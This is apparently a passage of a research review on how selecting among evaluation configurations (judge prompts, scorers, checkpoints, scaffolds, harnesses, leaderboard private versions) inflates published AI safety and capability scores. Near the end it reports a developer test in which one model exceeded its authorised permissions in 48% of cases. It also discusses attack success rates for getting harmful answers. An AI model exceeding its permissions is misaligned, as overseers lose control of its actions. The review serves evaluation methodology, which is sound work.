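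Zhang and colleagues ran two smaller checks on truly new items, using one model and the law questions. In the first, SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points higher than the score of the same weighted mix on new items. In the second, they ran the search ten times. On new items, the prompts it returned averaged 35.2% and the weighted mixes averaged 34.4%, so the choice of target alone changed the result by 0.8 points. Both differences are imprecise, and a related comparison in the second check has a 95% interval almost five points wide.

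SIREN in this form estimates the score of a nearly equal mix of the shortlisted configurations, but a developer usually publishes a safety score for just one. Even perfect intervals would therefore be for a different quantity than the published score. SIREN also takes the shortlist as given, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

### Searches that reuse the same items

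A search can also build each new candidate on the last winner and test every candidate on the same items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studies this with models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. The tasks are sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages, and solving grade-school math problems. Scores on another 600 items, which the loop never uses, serve as estimates of the true scores.

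The study's formula for overstatement, used in the twenty-checkpoint example, covers the best candidate in a round, whether or not the loop keeps it. Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the overstatement, just as publishing only scores that reach a target does. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points, the logged gain will average 2.6 points in the cases where the loop accepts the rewrite.

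With an allowance for this filter, the model behind the formula predicted the average overstatement of changes accepted in the first round quite well:

| Items used for selection | Predicted overstatement (points) | Observed overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The predictions were less accurate for individual tasks than on average. With 16 items, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points in one setting, but the observed overstatement was 1.9. In another, the prediction was 7.0 and the observed value was 12.9. Each of these results is based on only four to six accepted changes. The predictions also needed a separate pilot run, with a large evaluation set, to estimate how good the rewrites typically were, and an evaluator with one final score has no such run.

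After the first round, the formula no longer strictly applies because part of the current instructions' score comes from luck on the same items. In a preregistered experiment with eight runs per setting, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

Existing prompt optimizers also overstated their gains. GEPA, which rewrites prompts after examining their failures, gained 38.8 points on question sorting when measured on 16 validation items, but 19.2 on held-out items. When it started from its own best earlier program, the measured gain was 25.0 points and the held-out gain was 1.6. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the formula's prediction. For another optimizer, MIPROv2, the formula predicted too large an overstatement on question sorting, 9.0 points when the actual figure was 5.5.

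Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't solve this. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain by 7.4 and 12.3 points in the two question-sorting settings, compared with simply keeping whatever scored better. The other rules in the experiment also did no better than that simple rule over whole runs.

Fresh items worked better than any of these rules as a check on the reported gain. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 new items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop itself uses with 16 items. This check removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But 64 items are too few to measure a gain of a few points, which takes a few hundred according to *Self-Improvement Loops*. A correction calculated from the loop's logs was about right on average but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8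 points in individual settings.

### Fixing the configuration before the model exists

Preregistration protects a study because researchers commit to an analysis before they have the data. This protection is weak with language models, since anyone can try a released model on the data before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register every setting, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

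The idea was tested on two tasks known to have no effect. In the first, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public language models were not yet widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews should be zero. In the second, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. A researcher hoping to find AI-written reviews would want the model to label more reviews as AI-written, and one hoping to show that a diet program worked between the two days would want it to pick the second day more often.

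Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations differed in prompt wording, sampling settings, and whether the model received items one at a time or ten at a time. A result counted as a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

The published results include 23 false findings among 197 usable results for the reviews (12%) and 44 among 184 for the diaries (24%). A researcher who tried every configuration would have found at least one false finding on 12 of the 19 models with usable results for the reviews, and on 15 of 18 for the diaries.

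Most of these configurations failed on the next model. Six of the 23 for the reviews and 12 of the 44 for the diaries survived, so switching models would have blocked the false finding 74% and 73% of the time, respectively. In the run that Thomas and colleagues preregistered themselves, one of seven survived.

For the diaries, the survival rate of 27% is close to the 24% of all configurations that originally crossed the threshold, so success on one model was almost no help in predicting success on the next. The survival rate is this high mainly because the threshold is low. A model that picked days by tossing a fair coin would reach 53% in about 31% of tests with 100 pairs. As Thomas and colleagues note, a conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached.

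For the reviews, the survival rate was about twice the overall rate, so some of the effect did carry over between models. In four of the six surviving cases, the models had received the reviews ten at a time. Three consecutive models labelled more reviews as AI-written in this format. Preregistration can't remove such a systematic difference if the next model shares it. Both models also saw the same 100 items, so the experiment can't distinguish chance effects of those items from a quirk of one model.

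The safeguard still worked reasonably well when Thomas and colleagues assumed a more strategic researcher, who would register either the configuration with the highest result so far or the one that had worked most often. It blocked at least 60% of the false findings in both cases. In simulations with a real effect added to the diaries, the next model detected the effect about as often as a second test of the same model did. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

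A developer can't replace the safety score of the model it is releasing with a later model's score. But it can register the judge, the prompts and the threshold before the checkpoint exists, and then apply them unchanged. That would stop anyone from fitting the test to the checkpoint, though it wouldn't correct a judge that is lenient toward every model.

### The price of held-out items

Holding items back for the final score works without a count of the candidates or a description of how the evaluator chose among them, but it makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator sets aside 200 of 400 requests for the final score, its standard error is √2 (about 1.41) times what it would be with all 400.

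Whether to hold back half the items depends on how extensive the search was. With five equal, independent candidates, the winner's uncorrected score on all 400 requests has a typical error of 1.34 standard errors. With six, the typical error is 1.42, slightly more than the 1.41 for a held-out half. Holding back half the items therefore gives a smaller typical error from about six candidates onward, or from roughly 75 if the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8. An evaluator who cares more about overstatement than about typical error should switch to a held-out half at a smaller number of candidates.

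If a configuration has no failures on 200 held-out requests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5%. The corrected limit is the same for the best of 20 configurations if it has no failures on the full 400 requests. With more than 20 candidates, holding out half the requests gives a tighter limit than the correction. The held-out limit is also valid when the number of candidates is unknown.

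Splitting the items also makes the choice less reliable. In the example with true scores of 91% and 89%, halving the requests lowers the better configuration's chance of being chosen from 83% to 75%, and the average true score of the chosen configuration from about 90.7% to 90.5%.

New requests avoid both problems. A developer who has tested 20 checkpoints on 400 requests already has 8,000 answers, and testing only the winner on 400 new requests adds 5%. Writing the new requests may cost more than running them. The evaluator also has to stop after seeing the new score, because if a disappointing result leads to another change in the judge's instructions, the new requests have become part of the search.

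None of these experiments followed an evaluator through an informal search and then checked the published score on new items. The corrections by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues started from complete score tables, and the other safeguards needed new items or a new model. Most of the benchmarks also measured capabilities, with answers scored by an answer key or a software test. Two of the 14 leaderboards used a judge model, but Xu and colleagues took its labels as given, so measuring the effect of rerunning or replacing the judge would require a separate test.

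## Experiments that vary the configuration of a safety evaluation

A search correction could remove more or less of a selected score's gain, depending on which part of the configuration the evaluator varied. Researchers have changed judges, checkpoints, sampling settings and the software around a model while keeping other parts of the test fixed. In several of these experiments, scores changed by much more than chance can explain.

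### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

Zhang compared twelve wordings of the judge's instructions. In six, the judge had to break each answer into separate claims, and in the other six it had to give one overall verdict. Within each group of six, three versions described the judge as an expert and three used neutral language. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers, which came from six models.

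DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the twelve versions. An evaluator who kept the most lenient version could publish a safety score of 86.7%, although the average is 73.8%. Chance explains only a small part of that 12.9-point gap. At a harmful rate of 26.2%, the standard error with 400 requests is 2.2 points. If the twelve versions were independent and had the same true score, the highest measured score would exceed it by 1.63 standard errors on average, or 3.6 points. The other 9.3 points are a systematic difference, which would reappear on new requests.

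Even 3.6 points overstates the effect of luck, because the judge read the same answers each time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels, averaged 0.62 across pairs of versions. When two versions flag equally many answers, kappa equals the correlation between their labels, and a correlation of 0.62 would lower the 3.6 points to 2.2. Most versions were also not close to the most lenient, as the second-lowest rate was 15.3% and the third-lowest 17.8%. For the two lowest alone, the covariance formula gives 0.3 points of search optimism if the gap between them is real, and 0.6 if they are equally lenient. A correction would therefore raise a reported 13.3% to about 14%, still far below the average of 26.2%.

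The same calculation for all six models gives a mixed picture. The last column assumes 12 equal, independent candidates.

| Model tested | Average harmful rate (%) | Lowest rate (%) | Gap (points) | Most that luck explains on average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.2 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.1 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
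| GPT-4.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1's highest and lowest rates differ by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.6. Chance could account for the whole gap, since twelve equally strict versions with a correlation of 0.62 would produce a gap of about that size. The interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show a real difference because the highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative.

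Most of the variation came from small changes in wording. Two neutral versions began with instructions that few evaluators would consider different tests, but DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

The effect of a lenient judge depends on the model under test, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Asking the judge for one overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim analysis raised DeepSeek V3's average harmful rate from about 23% to 30%, but lowered MiniMax M2's from 2.8% to 0.4%.

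How much the score varies also depends on the requests. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between versions. No other category moved by more than 5.4. A test without copyright requests would probably have given much steadier scores, because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful.

Without human labels, we can only assume that the 9.3 points are inflation. The average version may be too strict, and the most lenient one may be correct.

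### Changing the whole scoring method

Zhang also split the twelve versions among three judge models, and GLM-5 gave the highest harmful rates. But GLM-5 used the third wording of every type, and those wordings were also the strictest when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the judging, so the higher rates could come from either the judge model or the wording.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the requests from the scoring more cleanly. They split each of five public safety benchmarks into its requests and its scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. They then scored 13 open models on every combination of requests and scorer. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers read that answer.

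The largest effect came from an older benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions. Its own scorer labelled 97% of the answers to its requests unsafe, while the other four scorers labelled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The safety score for one fixed set of answers therefore ranges from 3% to 88%, depending on the scorer. Even with only 100 requests, the standard error would be at most 5 points, so random variation in the choice of requests explains almost none of this range.

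Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points between scorers and 9.9 points between sets of requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models.

The disagreements were often about what counts as harm. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the requests that divided the scorers most, they found answers that explained how something harmful works without giving steps, and refusals that went on to discuss the topic. A scorer that flags any ethical concern marks many of these answers as harmful, while one that requires specific harmful detail does not. An evaluator who picks a scorer by its results is therefore partly picking a definition of harm.

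Changing the scorer can also change which model looks safer. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle moved, and one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine of the 13 positions. Some of that movement is probably due to chance, because models with similar rates can easily swap ranks.

Rankings also disagreed more for some kinds of harm than for others. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. Small samples lower such correlations, but they would also lower the correlation between privacy and the other categories within one benchmark, which was 0.69. The benchmarks therefore seem to measure different things under the label "privacy". Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name.

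### Checkpoints and random seeds

With checkpoints, a real difference in safety reaches the users, so only the luck in the chosen checkpoint's score needs correcting.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models (trained them further) on ordinary instructions and answers. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which fix the arbitrary choices a training program makes, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, producing 150 checkpoints in total. They tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests and used the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score.

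In the most extreme case, the scores of five checkpoints that differed only in their seed ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The models seem to have answered at a temperature of 0.7, which makes each answer partly random, and this randomness adds to the effect of the seed.

One score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 9-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors. Five equally safe checkpoints with independent errors would differ by that much only about 1% of the time. But this gap was selected from 40 groups of five checkpoints, covering two models, two datasets, five passes and two temperatures. If the groups were independent, luck alone would produce at least one gap this large in roughly a third of such experiments.

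The answer changes if the errors are correlated, which is likely when the requests are shared. With a correlation of 0.5, luck would produce such a gap in fewer than one experiment in 100, so most of the difference would have to be real. A full score table could show which case applies, but the two published scores are not enough.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, checked whether choosing a checkpoint had inflated their results. They train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe behaviour it has learned, such as switching to French after a code word. Their score is the share of 100 questions for which at least one of five answers names the behaviour. The score measures self-reports rather than safety, but the selection problem is the same because they saved eight checkpoints of the add-on in each setting and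 reported one.

For the check, they split the 100 questions at random into two halves, picked the best checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other. They did this 200 times in each of seven settings. In every setting, the average held-out score was within 0.3 points of the published score. By comparison, picking the best of eight equally good, independent checkpoints on 100 questions would inflate a score near 66% by about 6.7 points.

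The close match suggests that the choice of checkpoint was rarely in doubt or made little difference. It is weaker evidence about whether any single published score was lucky, because when the same checkpoint wins nearly every split, averaging its scores over random halves just returns its score on all 100 questions, including any luck on those questions. In one setting, Kutsyk and Zieliński also kept a checkpoint that lost in most splits, because its reports described the behaviour in more general terms. Both checkpoints scored about equally well on the full set, so the exception didn't raise the score, but it was a judgement that the 200 automatic splits could not reproduce.

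### Running the same test again

An evaluator can also vary only the randomness in the answers. *The Instability of Safety* tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 answers per prompt from four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

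For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. The match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

These numbers describe individual prompts, and a safety score averages over hundreds of them, so most of the changes cancel out. Suppose that 28% of the prompts are equally likely to get a safe or an unsafe response, and the rest always get the same result. Rerunning the test on 876 prompts would then move the score by a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. Someone who ran it 20 times and published the best run would overstate the average by about 1.7 points. Most real prompts get one result more often than the other, so the true figure is probably lower.

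This inflation comes entirely from luck, so a search correction works best for repeated runs. An evaluator who kept the results of all 20 runs could more simply publish their average. Picking the best temperature is different because temperature can change a model's actual behavior.

Copyright was again the least stable topic. For 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 answers received the same label. This was true of none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Zhang found that judges labelling the same answers disagree most about copyright, so some of this instability may come from the judge rather than the model. At temperature zero, the labels for one model's answers varied on 81 prompts, and the judge alone caused the variation on at least 9 of them.

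### The software around the model

Companies often place a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times and combines the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

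The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and call simple tools, and the second had another copy of the model criticise its draft. Each changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into parts, had the model answer each separately, and merged the answers. This scaffold lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

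The effects differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If each developer tried all four setups on these roughly 500 questions and published the best score, Llama 4's would be 29.8%, which is 13 points above the average of its four scores. Luck explains at most about 1.7 of those points. GPT-5.2's would be 45.8%, only 2 points above its average, and luck could explain the whole difference. Both developers would have tried the same number of setups, but a search correction would matter much more for GPT-5.2.

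A systematic score difference between scaffolds doesn't necessarily mean that models behave more or less safely. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras tested five models on 200 bias and truthfulness questions with the options restored. This recovered 40% to 91% of the lost score for four models and none of it for Llama 4. A fresh set of multiple-choice questions would reproduce the original drop, even though much of it comes from how the scaffold handles that format.

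The format mattered without map-reduce as well. Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options:

| Benchmark | Questions | Safe with options (%) | Safe without options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Truthfulness | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 |

An answer key scored the first format and a judge model scored the second, so these gaps reflect changes in both the task and the scoring. The truthfulness gap is based on only 30 questions and could easily differ on a new set. The sycophancy gap varied widely by model, from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The least sycophantic of the five models was GPT-5.2 when questions had answer options and Claude Opus 4.6 when they didn't.

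An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching answers for certain phrases, although the preregistered plan called for a judge model. When Gringras later rescored the answers with the judge, only one of the five exploratory findings compared stayed about the same. A result for DeepSeek went from a drop of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6. Either method could produce a striking result without trying many candidates, so a correction based on the number of attempts would have missed the problem.

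### Specification curves

Gringras also used a specification curve, a method from research on how much analysts' choices affect published findings. The analyst lists the reasonable ways to analyse a data set, runs all of them, and plots the results in order of size. Readers can then see whether a published result is typical or lies at one end of the range.

The main curve contained 18 analyses, which varied the benchmarks and models included and the treatment of answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. A broader curve varied nine choices and contained 384 analyses, of which 256 included map-reduce. The effect of map-reduce was negative in 249 of those 256 and significantly negative in 233.

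The scaffold with a critic did worse, lowering the average safety score by 0.8 points in the main analysis, a small but statistically significant drop. But in the broader curve, 74% of the analyses showed a significant improvement. A researcher who ran just one analysis could have reported either a drop or an improvement in good faith.

Zhang's twelve harmful rates for DeepSeek V3 form a small specification curve. If a developer published 13.3%, a reader could see that it was the lowest rate on the curve without knowing whether the developer had tried twelve versions or one. This is an advantage after an informal search, because the curve shows what reasonable evaluators could have reported and doesn't require a record of what the developer tried.

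But a curve doesn't provide a correction, because its spread combines luck with systematic differences, and moving a score to the middle assumes that the middle is right. Agreement along the curve can also look stronger than it is. Gringras's 18 analyses largely reuse the same answers, so 18 significant results are much weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations would be.

Someone also has to choose which configurations to include, even for a specification curve. Gringras preregistered a plan with 29 choices and expected between 1,000 and 2,000 analyses, but the published curves contain 18 and 384, perhaps for good practical reasons. Zhang's twelve versions of the judge instructions may also cover only a small part of what other evaluators would write.

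### One answer or the worst of many

Some tests report an attack success rate, which is how often testers succeed in getting a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. A one-shot rate is how often a single answer is harmful, while a best-of-many rate is based on only the most harmful answer from several tries at each request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample would make both rates more precise, but they would still measure different things.

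The two rates can differ widely. If every request has a 2% chance of a harmful answer on each independent try, the one-shot rate is 2%, but 64% of requests produce at least one harmful answer in 50 tries. If instead 2% of requests always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, both rates are 2%, however many tries the testers get. Calculating one rate from the other requires knowing how the risk is spread across requests.

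Sampling settings can change that spread without changing the average. In a test with 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-shot rate stayed mostly flat across temperatures, except at the highest settings, while the chances for individual requests changed much more. A developer who chose the temperature by its one-shot rate would see little difference between settings that could have quite different best-of-many rates.

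A request that gets a harmful answer in 8 of 20 tries counts as safe by majority vote, as 0.4 of a failure in the average one-shot rate, and as a full failure in the best-of-20 rate. All three measures are legitimate, and the right one depends on how the system will be used. Someone who can keep asking until it works faces something close to the best-of-many rate. That rate is also the relevant one when evaluators deliberately look for a model's most dangerous capabilities.

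A best-of-many rate is supposed to include the effect of picking an extreme result. The difference between it and a one-shot rate is therefore not search optimism, and a correction that removed that effect would give the wrong answer.

Errors by the judge can make a model look less safe than it is when each request gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. A model that never gives a harmful answer would have a one-shot rate of 1%, but its best-of-50 rate would be 39%, because one wrong flag in 50 tries is enough to count the request as a failure. Having a second, independent judge check only the answers that the first one flagged would remove most of this error.

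## Audits of published scores and what developers disclose

As Thomas and colleagues point out, rerunning the reported configuration on the reported model may give a similar score even if someone picked that configuration for its score. A rerun on the same items reproduces the luck in the original score along with the real performance. Outsiders who doubt a published score can learn more by running configurations that the developer didn't report, or by finding traces of the ones the developer tried.

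### Rebuilding the range of plausible scores

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search tools use these models to match questions with documents. Many newer embedding models also take a short instruction, such as "Retrieve text based on user query". MTEB, a widely used public benchmark for embedding models, scores each model with a single instruction per task. Developers can replace the benchmark's instruction with their own.

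In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) checked how typical the published scores are. For each of 11 tasks, three language models each wrote 15 instructions from the task's name and description. Removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 instructions per task, averaging about eight words. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six open models with every instruction and compared the spread of scores with the published scores.

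Most of the models had published scores above the median of their own spread. An instruction chosen without looking at results would score above the median about half the time. We would expect a higher share if developers kept whichever instruction scored best. But one model's scores on 11 tasks are weak evidence. Even if the tasks were independent, a model would score above the median on at least eight of them 11% of the time by chance, and on at least nine 3% of the time.

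The default instructions weaken the case for deliberate selection. Three of the six models belong to one family, BGE, and use the instruction "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages" for every task, even classifying the sentiment of tweets. On that task and two others, their published scores were near the bottom of the spread, so it seems nobody searched for a good instruction. The other three models come from different developers but share the same defaults. A developer who had tried many wordings on its own model would probably have chosen different ones. These models may work better with instructions like those in their training data.

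Kostiuk and Enevoldsen don't infer intent either. They write that such selection "need not be intentional", since a developer may just publish the instruction that worked best during development.

Their comparison also measures sensitivity to the instruction's wording, which is separate from search optimism. On a task about Amazon reviews, the KaLM model scored between 80.8% and 95.8% depending on the instruction. The wording that gave KaLM its best score gave the mid-sized BGE model its worst, 64.8%. Gaps this large would probably reappear on new reviews, and anyone who copied KaLM's best instruction would benefit. A published score above the median can therefore be accurate for the published instruction but mislead people who write their own.

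The effect on rankings is less clear than the main text suggests. When the largest BGE model used its best instruction for each task and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. But when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen repeated the ranking 1,000 times on resampled tasks and instructions, in an appendix, its average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90. Any of the six models could come first, or close to it, if it had its best instructions and its rivals had their worst. Someone writing a paper that compares models can choose the instructions for all of them, whereas a developer on a public leaderboard can't choose its rivals' instructions.

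### Prompt hacking

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting one favourable prompt "prompt hacking". Kosch (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, had already used the term for researchers who adjust prompts until a language model produces the output they want. Kosch thinks researchers can do this inadvertently. The name follows p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

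Kostiuk and Enevoldsen cite Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) for the term. That paper, *Performance Manipulation*, studies a broader problem. It models a contest in which each entrant divides effort between creative work, which raises able entrants' scores more, and mechanical work such as brute-force tuning, which raises anyone's score. The organiser sees only the final performance. As AI makes mechanical work more productive, it can crowd out creative work until the results no longer show which entrants are able.

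Qiu and colleagues also had a language model count creative and mechanical techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanical techniques. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they can't test the prediction about AI. The scripts are useful to an auditor because they show some of the tuning behind a score, though not what a contestant tried and deleted.

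### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that uses votes to rate models on a scale like the one for chess players. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and could choose to publish only the best one's rating.

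Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025. Among the anonymous models, they counted 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic labs had none. They could not see the private versions' final ratings, so their audit reports how many candidates there were but not how each scored.

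To measure the possible gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap is unremarkable. A developer who always kept the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average, entirely from luck.

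Private versions on Chatbot Arena get different users and prompts, so their errors should be almost independent, unlike those of checkpoints tested on the same 400 requests. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and received about as many votes as the Aya models, the highest rating would have been about 22 points too high on average. On the usual scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes against the lower-rated model.

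Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. But they describe the two ratings as the extremes of the scores they obtained, so they may have chosen this pair because the gap was large.

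Their simulation of larger searches is harder to interpret. They say in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best rating, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. The simulated versions also appear to differ in true quality. If so, part of the gain comes from finding a better model, and a correction for search optimism should not remove that part.

Private testing also gives developers access to users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from such prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. New users ask for similar things, so this kind of improvement would also appear in new or held-out votes, and a correction for luck would not remove it.

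Most of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They accept that developers can have good reasons to test unreleased models anonymously. Among other changes, they want Chatbot Arena to permanently publish the score of every submitted version and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Another option would be to rate a released model only on votes cast after its release, which would serve as held-out items.

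### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, published twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. The scores cover two harnesses (the software around a model) at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

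| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9%, the highest of the twelve scores. The choice of reasoning effort contributed little to that score, which is only 1.6 points above the 98.3% average of the six Provider Adapter scores, a gap that luck could explain. The choice of harness mattered far more. At the same effort level, the Standard harness gives 54.8%, and luck can't plausibly explain a 45-point gap.

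The pattern was similar in November, when ARC Prize tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% required a special test setup.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. When OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT, the model's score on the public games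 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

OpenAI's post also describes an informal selection. Its researchers examined the harness because the low score puzzled them, and they might not have looked so closely if a faulty setting had made the score too high. The two settings are well justified because they match how people use the model, and a gain of 25 points is too large to be luck. But a developer who investigates only disappointing results will mostly find errors that lower its scores.

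Readers can also mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. The improvement from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reflects a change of both model and harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasised that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. That is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

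The ARC Prize table is unusually informative, but it doesn't list every candidate. It has no column for the third harness ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in, which let the model write and execute code.

### Safety figures from developers

To judge a developer's own safety test, a reader would want to know how many checkpoints, prompts and thresholds the developer tried, how it chose which result to report, and whether it released the model it tested. Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena may not match the one available to paying customers. If the two differ, even an unbiased score for the tested version would not describe the one customers use.

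OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes one safety result of this kind, from a new test OpenAI built to measure whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

Luck in choosing a checkpoint can't explain a drop that large. If the test had 100 cases, the standard error of the 48% would be 5 points. The exact zero is less certain, because a checkpoint fixed in advance with no failures in 100 cases would still have a 95% upper limit of about 3% on its failure rate. For the best of 20 checkpoints, the limit would be about 6%. The phrase about safeguards could matter more than either limit. If GPT-6 Astra had safeguards during the test and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, some of the improvement would come from the safeguards rather than the model.

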